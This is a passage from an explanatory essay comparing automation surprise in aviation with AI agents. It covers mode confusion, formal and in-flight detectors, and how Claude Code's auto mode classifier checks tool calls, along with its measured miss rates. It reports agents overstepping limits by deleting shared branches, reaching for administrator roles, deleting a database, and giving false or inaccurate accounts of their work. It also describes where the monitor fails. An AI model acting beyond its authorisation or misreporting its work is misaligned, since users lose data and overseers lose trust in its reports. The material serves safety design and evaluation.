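Researchers disagree about why automation surprises operators. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain it by attention. They argue that an operator who has seen the automation work well for a long time comes to trust it too much, and checks it less often than he would if he divided his attention among the instruments ideally. Each uneventful period then seems to confirm that he can check less.

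Amy Rankin, Rogier Woltjer and Joris Field start from how people make sense of a situation. An operator uses a frame, his current understanding of what is going on, to interpret what he sees and form expectations. He fits new evidence into the frame until the discrepancy becomes too large, and then he has to find a new one. People do this all the time, and it usually works. On this account, a surprise may simply be the moment when the old frame stopped fitting, so it doesn't show that the operator was careless.

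De Boer and Dekker used the Dutch survey to compare the two explanations, deriving three predictions from each:

| | Poor monitoring | Sensemaking | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust after a surprise | Drops considerably | May stay the same | Unchanged for 59% |
| Who discovers it | An alert or a colleague | Often the operator | The operator in 89% |
| Main cause | Too much trust, poor awareness | Gaps in knowledge | Disputed |

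The researchers concluded that the data fitted sensemaking on all three. The first result is the strongest. Only 17 of 180 pilots rated their loss of trust at 4 or higher on a scale from 1 to 6, so a single surprise usually did not make them distrust the system. But pilots gave these ratings from memory, and the researchers acknowledge that reported trust can differ from behavior. The problem with the wording of the question affects the second result.

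The third is weaker. Pilots could give several causes for each event, and they gave 315 for 180 events. They named a system malfunction in 63% of events. De Boer and Dekker count this as evidence of poor understanding, arguing that certified aircraft systems seldom malfunction and that pilots often call behaviour a malfunction when they don't understand it. This is plausible, but the survey did not test it.

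De Boer and Dekker give lack of knowledge as 19% and too much trust as 12%, but these figures may not be comparable. The 12% is a share of all the causes given, while the 19% appears to be a share of events. If so, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge, because its 38 mentions amount to 21% of events. When pilots rated how often each factor plays a part in general, lack of knowledge averaged slightly higher (3.1 out of 6) than too much trust (2.9).

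Eye-tracking doesn't settle the matter either. Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens (2007) combined it with observations of pilots' behavior on automated flight decks. De Boer and Dekker list this study among several studies of "looking but not seeing", in which a person looks at an indicator without taking in what it means. The poor-monitoring account can explain this as a failure of attention, and the sensemaking account as a failure to fit the evidence into a frame.

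At San Francisco, the explanations seem to work together. According to Bramble's account in AeroSafety World, the instructor did not detect the low speed for about 17 seconds, and the pilot flying did not detect it for at least 24. Both believed that the autothrottle was controlling the speed. This affected where they looked, because a pilot who thinks the speed is under automatic control has good reason to concentrate on the runway and the descent. "Overtrust" is an accurate description, but it doesn't explain where the trust came from. The false belief led to the poor monitoring, and fatigue and a heavy workload made it worse.

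The explanation a designer accepts affects what they build. If the main problem is attention, the remedies are reminders, alerts and training that keeps operators checking. If operators lack the knowledge to interpret what they see, a reminder to look at the display won't help much. The designer should instead use fewer modes, show what each will do next, and let operators practise with ambiguous situations. The NTSB recommended measures of both kinds, including simpler automation, better training in how it works, more manual flying and a better alert.

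### Drivers and partial automation

Cars now combine automatic functions, so a driver, like the pilot with the autothrottle, can be wrong about the car's mode for some time before its behaviour reveals the mistake. Adaptive cruise control adjusts the speed to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, and lane centring steers the car between the painted lines. If the lines disappear at roadworks, the steering function may switch off while the cruise control stays on. The car keeps its speed and, on a straight road, its position. A driver who missed the small change on the dashboard has no other sign that she is now responsible for steering until the road bends.

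Understanding the system better appears to help drivers. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which drivers who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control were better at overriding unsafe behaviour than drivers who knew only how to operate it. This supports the sensemaking account, since drivers who know when the system will fail to brake know when to be ready.

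Their own experiment suggests that the benefit may not extend to language models. They asked 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools to write a cover letter under time pressure, with an assistant that suggested sentences. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the suggestions. Everyone watched a video about how to use the assistant, and for one randomly assigned group the video also explained how the assistant worked. That group understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions and wrote letters with more grammatical errors.

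The experiment is small, and a pilot study with eight people found the opposite. In the pilot, flawed suggestions made up 11% of those the better-informed group accepted and 22% of those the other group accepted. Knowing how a language model works might also be less useful than knowing how cruise control works. A driver who understands cruise control can predict when it will fail, but knowing that a language model predicts likely text doesn't help a writer tell which sentence contains the mistake, and it may make the writer more confident without making them better prepared.

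### Students using a general-purpose agent

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) make the most direct attempt to connect this research with AI agents. They watched 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent with this range of abilities. The students worked with invented documents and a test email account.

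Each student completed five tasks in the same order. The agent looked for a tuition deadline, wrote and sent an email to a professor, compared three internship offers, planned a two-day schedule, and checked whether an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, the student rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5 and described the most confusing or risky part.

Students trusted the agent least on the email task, rating their trust at 3.10 on average, against 3.80 to 3.95 for the other tasks. This was also where they most wanted it to ask before acting, with an average of 4.65 against 2.40 to 2.85. All 20 objected that the agent had sent the email without asking for confirmation, even though the task was to draft and send one. One student pointed out that he himself had told the agent to send it, but he still thought it should have stopped for a review because he might have wanted to change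 something.

Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning that the user regrets that the agent acted without explicit authorisation, even though it did the job competently. They distinguish it from automation surprise, in which the user doesn't understand what the system did or why. Here, the students understood that the agent had sent the email.

The distinction is useful for monitoring. A monitor that checked the email against the student's request would find no mismatch, since the request included sending. A monitor that predicted what the student expected might also let it pass. To catch the problem, a monitor would need to account for some people wanting a final look before a message reaches someone else, even after they have asked for it to be sent.

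The boundary is less clear in the data, however. The researchers did not ask students to predict what the agent would do, so some may have assumed that it would show a draft first, and been surprised when it sent the email as well as regretting it. The average rating for the email's success was 3.70, the lowest of the five, which suggests that some students were unhappy with what it said. The questionnaire also asked everyone to name something confusing or risky, which prompted objections that students might not otherwise have raised.

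The clearest example of surprise came from a smaller event, when the agent planned the schedule and then also saved it as a file. Eight of the 20 students said this surprised them, and one complained that the agent had "failed to mention" it. A terminal window on the students' screen showed the agent's file operations, so the information was probably available to them, just as the autothrottle's mode was available to the pilots. Displaying a record of an action doesn't guarantee that anyone will read or understand it.

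Pochampally and colleagues suggest that users withdraw trust when an action is both irreversible and visible to others. Their results are consistent with this but can't isolate the cause, because the email task differed from the others in several ways. For the assignment, the agent only gave advice and left the submission to the student. The fixed order of tasks could also have affected the ratings, and a version of OpenClaw that showed drafts before sending might have avoided the strongest objections.

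### Which findings carry over to agents

Pilots' training seems to strengthen the comparison with users of agents, although the fact that pilots operate machines with fixed functions is a separate objection. The captain at San Francisco had almost 10,000 hours of flying experience and had recently finished his ground and simulator courses on the 777, but he still misunderstood the autothrottle. Bramble cited a 2012 study in which pilots estimated that they had learnt about 42% of what they knew about such systems on the job. Most users of agents have no formal training and learn everything that way, so there is little reason to expect them to understand their systems better.

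Training affects how reports of surprise should be interpreted, though. Pilots have precise expectations from manuals and repeated practice, so they can recognise quite small departures. A new user of an agent may not know what to expect, and could see it take an unusual action and assume that it normally works this way. Untrained users could therefore have more false beliefs yet report fewer surprises.

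The claim about fixed functions is more serious. The 777's autothrottle has a short list of modes, and the rules for moving between them can be written down, so a pilot's belief that it is in speed mode is either true or false. Some agents also have explicit modes, such as a planning-only mode or a setting that requires approval before each command, and the research on mode confusion should apply fairly directly to those modes. A user who thinks an agent is in planning mode when it can edit files is in much the same position as a pilot who wrongly thinks the autothrottle is on.

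Modes of this kind do not govern most of what an agent does. Whether it fixes a nearby bug, asks a question or tidies up a folder depends on the wording of the request, the earlier conversation and the model, and the same request can lead to different actions on different occasions. There may be no change of mode for a display to announce before the agent deletes something it should have kept. Lemkin's freeze is an in-between case, because he treated a typed request as if it were a mode.

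Experience may also be less reliable with agents. An airline pilot can learn the quirks of a 777 over several years and expect them to stay the same. But a supplier can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the habits a user learnt with the old model may no longer apply.

The first two of the three conditions for automation surprise clearly apply to agents, since agents take many steps without a new command and users only partly understand what agents can do. The third is worse for agents in one respect. The display at San Francisco showed the correct mode, and the crew missed it. An agent's user often relies on the agent's own report of its work, and even a user who reads it carefully can be misled, because the report may be inaccurate. Tang and colleagues often found inaccurate reports in coding sessions.

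The crew and the user of a coding agent also differ in how much time they have to catch an error. The crew had about 70 seconds to discover theirs and were in the cockpit throughout. Someone using a coding agent may have hours to look through its changes, so the lessons about reading a display quickly matter less. If the user left the agent running and came back after a deletion that took seconds, those lessons don't help at all.

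Researchers could test more directly whether these findings transfer to agents by pausing an agent at intervals, asking its user to predict its next action, and comparing the prediction with what the agent does. This would detect false beliefs that have not yet caused a surprise, which neither the pilots' survey nor the student study could do. It would also distinguish students who had expected the email to be sent from those who had not.

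## Comparing a machine's state with what its operator believes

The pilot flying Asiana 214 believed the autothrottle was controlling his speed, but it was in hold mode and was not. Engineers can search for such errors before anyone flies the aircraft. They describe how the machine behaves and how a pilot would reasonably think it behaves, and a computer looks for a sequence of events after which the two descriptions differ. Other researchers have tried to detect these mismatches in flight. Both approaches need a description of what the operator believes, which is much harder to obtain than a description of the machine.

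### Two state machines side by side

A state machine is a list of the states a system can be in, with rules for how each event moves it from one state to another. An operator's mental model of the system can take the same form. Suppose a lamp's owner believes that it has two states, on and off, and that each press of the switch moves it from one to the other, but the lamp also has a dimmed state. The first press moves both the lamp and her model from off to on. The second press dims the lamp, but in her model it is now off.

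Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann's *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002) defines three kinds of disagreement. In an error state, the user believes the machine is in one mode when it is in another, as happened at San Francisco. In a blocking state, the user can trigger a change without knowing it is possible. For example, he may not know that approving a plan also lets the agent run commands. In an augmenting state, the user believes a change is available when it isn't, such as stopping the agent with a command it will not obey.

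An operator's model of the machine can leave things out without causing any of these problems. For example, a driver doesn't need to know which gear an automatic gearbox has chosen. The comparison therefore only needs to cover differences that affect what the operator expects.

Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, automated the search with model checking, in which a program tries every possible order of events and reports any that break a stated rule. Test pilots in a simulator behave more like real pilots than a few lines of code do, but they can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences. Rushby argues that completely searching a simplified model usually finds more problems than partially testing the real system, although his evidence comes from computer hardware and communication protocols.

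### The altitude capture on the MD-88

Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators of the DC-9 and MD-88 airliners. The autopilot's pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs. In vertical speed mode, it climbs at a rate the pilot sets, and in airspeed mode, it climbs at whatever rate holds a chosen speed. Neither mode limits how high the aircraft climbs. To make it stop at a certain altitude, the pilot arms altitude capture. When the aircraft gets close to that altitude, the autopilot automatically switches to a capture mode that levels it off smoothly, which also disarms altitude capture.

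One crew had permission to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain set 5,000 feet, which armed altitude capture, and began climbing at about 2,000 feet per minute. Just above 4,000 feet, he switched to airspeed mode. Three seconds later, the autopilot entered capture mode. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute, which put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode with nothing to stop the climb. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, he said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet after he intervened.

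In Rushby's version of the pilot's mental model, the pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs and altitude capture controls whether the climb has a limit. Once armed, the limit stays in force until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. The pilot and the autopilot agree as long as this rule holds:

pilot expects a level-off = altitude capture is armed, or the pitch mode is capture

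Rushby's program found the following sequence, which leaves out the detour through airspeed mode:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Autopilot will level off | Pilot expects a level-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms altitude capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Capture | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | **No** | **Yes** |

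When the aircraft nears the altitude, the autopilot changes in a way that the pilot's model leaves out, but his prediction of what will happen is still correct. It becomes wrong when he selects vertical speed, while the aircraft is still below 5,000 feet and climbing as he expects.

The cockpit display had one window for the pitch mode and another for armed modes. When the capture began, the first window showed the capture mode and the second changed from "ALT" to blank. The captain could not have read this and reacted in a tenth of a second. Once he had turned the wheel, the first window showed the pitch mode he had just chosen, so the blank second window was the only remaining sign of trouble. A normal capture also disarms the mode and blanks that window, so the captain had little reason to find it alarming.

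His remark was also mistaken. Altitude capture had armed, and his own adjustment cancelled the level-off. An investigator who relied on his explanation would have looked for a fault in the arming button.

### Repairs that cause new surprises

Leveson and Palmer, two researchers who had analysed the case by hand, proposed keeping altitude capture armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude. Rushby made this change in his model and ran the search again. The search found a new disagreement. If the pilot selected altitude hold during the climb, the repaired autopilot disarmed the capture, while the pilot's model still had it armed.

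Rushby undid that part of the repair, and the program found another problem. A pilot who pressed the capture button a second time during the level-off would believe she had cancelled it, but the aircraft would level off anyway. He then made the autopilot ignore the button during the capture, and the program found no disagreement in any of the seven reachable states. Each search took about a quarter of a second. Rushby says he has no idea whether his model matches the real autopilots, so the later problems he found in it may not exist in the aircraft.

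He also used the method to test a display. He added an event that randomly flips the pilot's belief about whether the capture is armed, to represent misremembering. He then added a light that is on exactly when the capture is armed, and had the simulated pilot check it before every action. With this check, her belief was correct after each action she took, even if she had forgotten the state in between.

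This result depends on the pilot looking at the light. None of the three pilots at San Francisco noticed the label announcing hold mode, and Rushby acknowledges that his method doesn't cover excessive demands on attention or difficulty recalling the right mental model. Other projects have therefore combined formal models with simulation. *Detecting Mode Confusion Through Formal Modeling and Analysis* describes how the avionics company Rockwell Collins and NASA Langley used an executable model of the automation to drive a simulated flight deck, so that designers, pilots and human-factors experts could review its behaviour together. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) pairs model checking with simulation to find possible surprises early in design.

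### Testing the predictions on pilots

Rushby's method needs an assumption about what the pilot has misunderstood. *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, 2014) instead assumes that the pilot understands the autopilot perfectly but may miss a change of mode.

A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens move between places. A transition can move tokens only if every place that feeds it holds one. Pizziol and colleagues use one token for the autopilot's state and another for the state the pilot believes it is in. Both tokens move when the pilot presses a button, but only the autopilot's token moves when the autopilot changes mode without the pilot noticing. Any later transition that requires both tokens in the old state then becomes impossible, or dead. A program can find dead transitions without a list of every false belief a pilot might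 hold.

The researchers designed an autopilot, used this method to find three potential conflicts in it, and put all three into a 15-minute flight for ten light-aircraft pilots in a simulator:

- Air traffic control told the pilot to level off below another aircraft. The speed was close to the maximum, so the autopilot climbed at 1,000 feet per minute to slow down.
- Near 11,000 feet, a brief overspeed disconnected the autopilot. The overspeed alarm suppressed the alarm that normally announces a disconnection.
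- During a descent near maximum speed, the autopilot tried to climb. Since the selected altitude was below the aircraft, it levelled off instead.

| Conflict | Pilots who faced it | Detected it | Resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb instead of levelling off | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Autopilot disconnected | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Levelling off instead of descending | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The pilots had been taught all of this in a tutorial and an hour of training before the flight. They had practised recovering from the three situations, had to explain the autopilot's logic, and knew that the flight would include abnormal situations. Even so, eight of the nine who faced the first conflict climbed too far. All eight said in the debriefing that they had noticed nothing, although the researchers had counted one pilot's reaction during the flight as detection. They had been busy entering instructions from air traffic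 control. In the second conflict, the pilots were watching the altimeter because they were about to reach their target altitude, and all of them saw that the aircraft kept climbing.

These results give some support to both of the explanations that researchers offer for automation surprise. Attention seems to account for the difference between the first two conflicts, while the third was mostly a failure of understanding. Eight pilots saw that something was wrong, but only one said he had understood it, and the others thought the autopilot had failed. This fits de Boer and Dekker's suspicion about pilots' reports of malfunctions, since the autopilot was working as its designers intended.

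The study is small, and every pilot met the conflicts in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. Pizziol and colleagues say their method produces no false positives, because every conflict it finds may remain unresolved. This is a modest claim, since it covers both a conflict that seven of ten pilots resolved and one that almost nobody did. The method may also miss some conflicts. It gives designers a list of situations, but they need experiments to learn which ones are dangerous.

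### Detectors that run during flight

A detector that works in flight has to estimate what the particular pilot wants at that moment. A research group at Purdue University does this by comparing intents, simple descriptions of where the pilot and the automation are each trying to take the aircraft. Each intent combines a change in speed (speeding up, slowing down or holding speed), a direction (turning left, turning right or flying straight) and a change in altitude (climbing, descending or staying level). This gives 27 combinations instead of a practically unlimited number of speeds, headings and altitudes.

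In *Fight deck human-automation mode confusion detection*, a thesis from this group, Lyu infers the pilot's intent by comparing the target the pilot has set with the aircraft's current state. If the altitude dial reads 5,000 feet and the aircraft is at 3,000, the pilot wants to climb. Lyu infers the automation's intent with a fuzzy hidden Markov model, a statistical model that estimates a hidden state from measurements that tend to accompany it. "Fuzzy" means that a reading can count partly as climbing and partly as level flight. The model learns from flight data, so it doesn't require the manufacturer's confidential description of the autopilot. The detector flags mode confusion when the two intents differ.

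*Human-Machine Interaction (HMI) Issues*, the group's overview of its work, lists an incident in which this kind of conflict could arise. In 1994, the speed protection on an Airbus A310 at Paris switched the automation from vertical speed mode to a climb. If a pilot has set a lower altitude when this happens, the inferred intents are "descend" for the pilot and "climb" for the automation, and the detector flags the conflict.

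Lyu validated the inference methods and the detector on flight data. The group's tests used simulator data with errors such as turning a knob too far, too late or in the wrong direction. These tests can show whether a detector recognises known errors. To learn how often it would interrupt a crew for no reason, researchers would also need to run it on many ordinary flights, where real conflicts are rare.

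Applying the rule to the two cases above exposes two more difficulties. On the MD-88, the captain had set 5,000 feet and the aircraft was climbing towards it, so the captain's and the autopilot's intents were both "climb" until it passed that altitude. A detector that compared only current intents would probably have flagged the problem just as the captain noticed it himself. To flag it earlier, when he turned the wheel, the detector would have had to detect that the capture was no longer armed and predict what the autopilot would do at 5,000 feet.

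At San Francisco, the altitude dial was at 3,000 feet because the pilot had set it in case he had to abandon the landing. A detector that inferred his intent from the dial would have concluded that he wanted to climb, so it would have found no conflict when the automation began climbing. It could have avoided this mistake by accounting for the aircraft being on approach. Comparing the aircraft's speed with its target might have helped later, since it was 5 knots too slow 16 seconds before the caution alert sounded. Nobody has shown that a flag at that point would have saved the aircraft.

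Pilots' control inputs are another possible signal. In *Identifying Mode Confusion in Recorded Aircraft Data*, Thomas, Kwon and Landry (2015) found that confused pilots made inputs that worked against the automation. They concluded that more experiments would be needed to establish a general marker of mode confusion in flight data. A pilot who works against the automation has usually noticed that something is wrong, so this signal would tend to come late. On the MD-88, it would have been absent when the problem began, because the captain's adjustment was meant to speed up the climb towards the altitude the autopilot was also heading for.

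Detectors can also use the mission as a reference. In *GHOST*, Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron reconstruct what the pilot has done from the flight data and from models of the mission and its procedures. They then look for conflicts that matter to the mission's success and apply countermeasures. The system therefore depends less on a single dial setting, but a pilot may depart from the planned mission for a good reason.

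More recently, George Mason University (2026) has offered companies a licence for a device that learns from historical flight records and displays in real time the probability that the automation is wrongly configured. The university says in a marketing flyer that the device significantly improves crews' ability to recognise and respond to problems, but this is much weaker evidence than an experiment with pilots.

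### Distance from the plan a person expects

The detectors above compare one current intention with another. A robot that plans many steps ahead can surprise people even when they know its goal. Yu Zhang and colleagues' *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2017) addresses this problem. A plan is explicable if it is close to what a person would expect the robot to do. The robot chooses the plan π that minimises

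cost(π) + α × d(π, π_E)

where π_E is the plan the person expects, d is the distance between the two plans, and α determines how much extra cost the robot accepts in order to be less surprising. If α is zero, the robot ignores expectations altogether.

There are several ways to define the distance. A simple one counts actions:

d(π, π_E) = 1 − (number of actions in both plans ÷ number of distinct actions in either plan)

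Suppose a user asks a coding agent to remove temporary files and expects it to list the files, delete the temporary ones and run the tests. The agent plans those three actions, but also plans to edit a settings file and publish the project. The plans share three of five distinct actions, so the distance is 1 − 3/5, or 0.4. The distance would also be 0.4 if the two extra actions were harmless, such as reading the manual and checking the date. A monitor would need to weight actions by the harm they could do and consider their order, which this formula ignores. Grigorev lost his websites after his agent acted on a file sooner than he expected.

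Zhang and colleagues estimate a plan's explicability without writing out the plan the person expects, which is in that person's head. They have people label each of a robot's actions with the task it seems to serve, and train a statistical model to predict these labels. The explicability of a new plan is the share of its actions for which the model can find a task. This measures whether people can make sense of an action, not whether they want it.

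Model reconciliation changes the person's belief instead of the robot's plan. The idea comes from Tathagata Chakraborti and colleagues' *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). Suppose a robot takes the long way round because a corridor is blocked, and a person who doesn't know this expects the short route. Telling her about the blockage makes the long route the best one in her model too. Formally, the robot looks for the smallest set of corrections E such that

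cost of π in (H + E) = lowest cost of any plan in (H + E)

where H is the person's model of the task and H + E is that model after the corrections. The robot doesn't have to explain everything it knows, only enough to make its plan the sensible choice.

An explanation of this kind could help an agent's user, as a message about the autopilot's logic might have helped in the third simulator conflict. It is safe only if the corrections are true. Lemkin's agent gave him a false one when it said he could not roll back the database. Even when the explanation is true, the agent still needs the user's permission to act. A user may understand why deleting an old folder is the easiest way to free up space and still want to keep the folder.

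Researchers in other fields have also proposed distances. Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, measures conflict between an operator and an automatic controller in an industrial plant by the difference in what each observes, how each interprets it and what each does. For a single valve, the distance in action is the difference between the operator's setting and the controller's. Wen also proposes that the severity of a conflict is e^*d* − 1, where *d* is the distance. The severity therefore depends on the units of *d*. For settings of 20% and 60% open, it is about 0.5 when *d* is written as 0.4, and over 200 quadrillion when *d* is written as 40. Wen recognises that human interpretation is difficult to quantify because the way people reach decisions is still a "black box". The formula can give a precise number even when it relies on an inaccurate guess about what the operator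 believes.

### Modelling a language-model agent

These methods best suit an agent's permission settings. An agent might have three settings: plan without changing anything, ask before each command, and run commands automatically. It might also let the user permanently approve a type of command. Suppose the user approves one deletion and believes he has allowed only that one, but the software records permission for all later deletions. His belief no longer matches the machine's state, but nothing looks wrong until the agent deletes something else without asking.

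A designer can search for such cases one command at a time if the rules for different commands don't affect one another. Each command is either approved or not under one of three settings, which gives six machine states and six possible beliefs, or at most 36 combinations to check. Considering 20 types of command together would give about three million machine states.

The same approach could have exposed the shared database behind the Replit deletion. If a designer had included the usual expectation of separate databases in a model of the user, the model would have conflicted with the real system the first time the agent wrote to the database. An advantage of looking for plausible beliefs at the design stage is that the designer would not have needed to know anything about Lemkin.

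Modeling what an agent does within its permissions is much harder, because nobody can list every possible response to a request. Designers could sort tool calls into broad classes, much as the Purdue group reduced flight to 27 intents. For example, they could classify each call by whether it reads or changes something, whether it stays inside the project, and whether it is easy to undo, which gives eight classes. But someone has to judge whether a command is easy to undo, whereas an autopilot's dials and sensors report numbers.

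Users of AI agents also provide less evidence of what they believe than pilots do. A pilot adjusts controls throughout a flight, while a user may type two sentences and leave. A plan that the user has read and approved may be the best available record of what they expect, since a monitor can measure how far the agent's later actions depart from it. But this record is incomplete, since a plan that says "update the database" would not have revealed that Lemkin thought there were two databases.

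An agent's tool call can wait while a monitor compares it with the user's request. This makes an agent easier to monitor in one respect than an aircraft, which can't pause in flight while someone checks whether the pilot wants it to climb. If the call waits, the monitor doesn't need to predict the agent's next action, but it still has to decide whether the user would want it.

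## Checking each action against what the user asked for

In Claude Code's auto mode, a monitor checks tool calls before they run, judging them against the user's own messages. Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 for developers who didn't want to approve every command by hand and might otherwise have turned off permission checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the rules and reports the error rates, and other researchers have since tested the system on harder cases.

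### From proposal to decision

Auto mode immediately allows tools that can't change anything, such as those that read a file or search the project's text. It also follows the user's existing permission rules, such as one that allows a code formatter, unless they are very broad. It sets aside a rule like "always allow Python" because that would let the agent run any program it wrote.

Auto mode also lets the agent write and edit files inside the project folder. Checking every edit would slow down ordinary coding, and Anthropic reasons that developers can review these edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files.

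All other tool calls go to a classifier, a language model instructed to allow or block each one. These include shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, changes to files outside the project, and the creation of subagents, which are extra agents that take on part of the task. At launch, the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tool results.

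The classifier first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the call, the call runs. Otherwise, the same model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and the call is blocked only if the second answer is also to block. Most calls pass the first stage and so skip the slower second one.

When auto mode blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of a way around the block. After repeated blocks, control returns to the user.

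### Authorised or merely useful

The classifier's instructions have a fixed part and three lists that users can change. The first list describes the repositories, storage and services the user trusts, which by default is only the repository the agent is working in. The second has more than 20 rules about what to block, such as irreversible deletions, sending internal data outside, turning off logs, and changing shared resources that the agent didn't create. The third lists exceptions, such as installing software packages that the project already declares. The classifier checks a call against the block rules, then the exceptions, then what the user said.

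This final step separates authorisation from relevance. An action is relevant if it helps to achieve the user's goal, and authorised if the user has given permission for it. Anthropic's instructions treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Overeager actions are relevant by definition, so a monitor that checked only for relevance would let them through. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent that was asked to set up read-only access to billing data tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode detected that this role would have provided far more power than anyone had asked for, along with the billing access.

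Another of Anthropic's internal incidents began when a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a project. Developers keep local branches on their own computers and remote branches on a server they often share with colleagues. The agent listed the remote branches, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

Under auto mode, the command that lists the branches would go to the classifier because it is a shell command, but the first stage should allow it because it changes nothing. The deletion would also go to the classifier, and the first stage should flag it as destructive. In the second stage, the deletion matches the rule against irreversible loss and none of the exceptions Anthropic describes, so only the user's words could authorise it. Deleting old branches clearly serves her request, but she did not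 mention the server, name any branches or explain what counted as old, and she may have meant only the local ones. Anthropic concludes that auto mode should block the command. The agent could then show her a list, and if she replied "delete those four from the server", she would have authorised those four deletions.

The classifier also has to work out what a command does. If the agent writes a harmful command into a file and then runs the file, the instructions tell the classifier to judge the command inside it. They also tell it to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order.

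A subagent's actions are harder to check against what the user asked for, because the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages in the subagent's session. Anything the main agent asks for therefore looks authorised. To address this, auto mode checks each assignment when the main agent hands it over, while the user's messages are still available for comparison.

### Anthropic's error rates

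Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions. It measured false negatives on 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards.

| | Acceptable calls blocked | Overeager actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage makes the system usable. In a session of 110 tool calls, roughly the average in SWE-chat, the first stage alone would wrongly block about nine. Both stages together would wrongly block about one call every two or three sessions. If 1 call in 1,000 is overeager, about one in 90 of the first stage's blocks would be correct, compared with about one in six for the two stages together.

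The drawback is that more overeager actions get through. Out of 100 of them, the first stage would stop about 93, and the slower second stage would then release about ten of those. More than half of the misses would therefore be actions that the first stage had correctly flagged.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, often because it took a loose remark as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes waiting for review) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the project's history on the server. The classifier can also treat approval of one action as permission for similar ones later. Step-by-step reasoning may give the model more opportunity to find such a remark and use it to justify the action, although Anthropic does not report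 testing this.

Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good. It also tried giving the classifier only the tool calls, without the user's messages. This version missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The 17% is about nine of the 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic does not say whether the 10,000 calls include the file reads and edits that skip the classifier. If they do, the false positive rate among the calls the classifier checked would be higher than 0.4%.

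### An independent test

Anthropic warned in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this soon afterwards in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 prompts for four kinds of task: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services, and deleting stored files. The prompts varied in how explicit the instruction was, how many items it could refer to, and how much damage a mistake could do. For example, an explicit prompt included "cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a", while a vague one included "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention".

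For each prompt, a fixed rule used the ticket number, owner and part of the system to determine which items the user had authorised the agent to change. The researchers placed similar items next to the authorised ones, so job-dev-4812-a might be authorised while job-dev-4812-s was off limits. The agent, also Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked in isolated environments with imitation tools and attempted 253 actions that changed something. Claude Opus labelled each action by comparing its targets with the authorised list. A person checked 50 labels and agreed with 44.

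The results look very different from Anthropic's:

| | Anthropic | Ji and colleagues, all actions | Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable actions | 52 | 142 | 91 |
| Let through | about 9 | 115 | 64 |
| False negative rate | 17% | 81.0% | 70.3% |
| Acceptable actions | about 10,000 | 111 | 69 |
| Blocked | about 40 | 22 | 22 |
| False positive rate | 0.4% | 19.8% | 31.9% |

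File edits account for the difference between 81.0% and 70.3%. The agent made 93 of its changes by editing files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier, and 51 of those edits were unauthorised. Leaving out the edits removes these 51 misses, but it also removes 42 acceptable edits, so the false positive rate rises even though the number of false blocks stays at 22.

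Of the 51 unauthorised edits, 49 came from the task of deleting stored files. When the agent could not find the command it needed, it edited a project file that listed the stored items, and the test counted this as deleting them. With a real storage service, editing a local list would normally leave the stored files untouched, so the 81.0% depends partly on how the researchers built the environment. But some projects keep the settings of live systems in project files, and a bad edit there could take down a service. Even without this task, auto mode let through 37 of 58 unauthorised actions, or 64%.

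The remaining gap with Anthropic's 17% probably comes mainly from the choice of cases. Anthropic's sample consisted of actions that stood out enough for someone to object, while Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. To tell these targets apart, the classifier often needed to know who owned a job or branch. The agent could look this up, but the classifier does not receive tool results. Ji and colleagues say that their rates are not directly comparable with the 17% and do not show a flaw in Anthropic's measurement.

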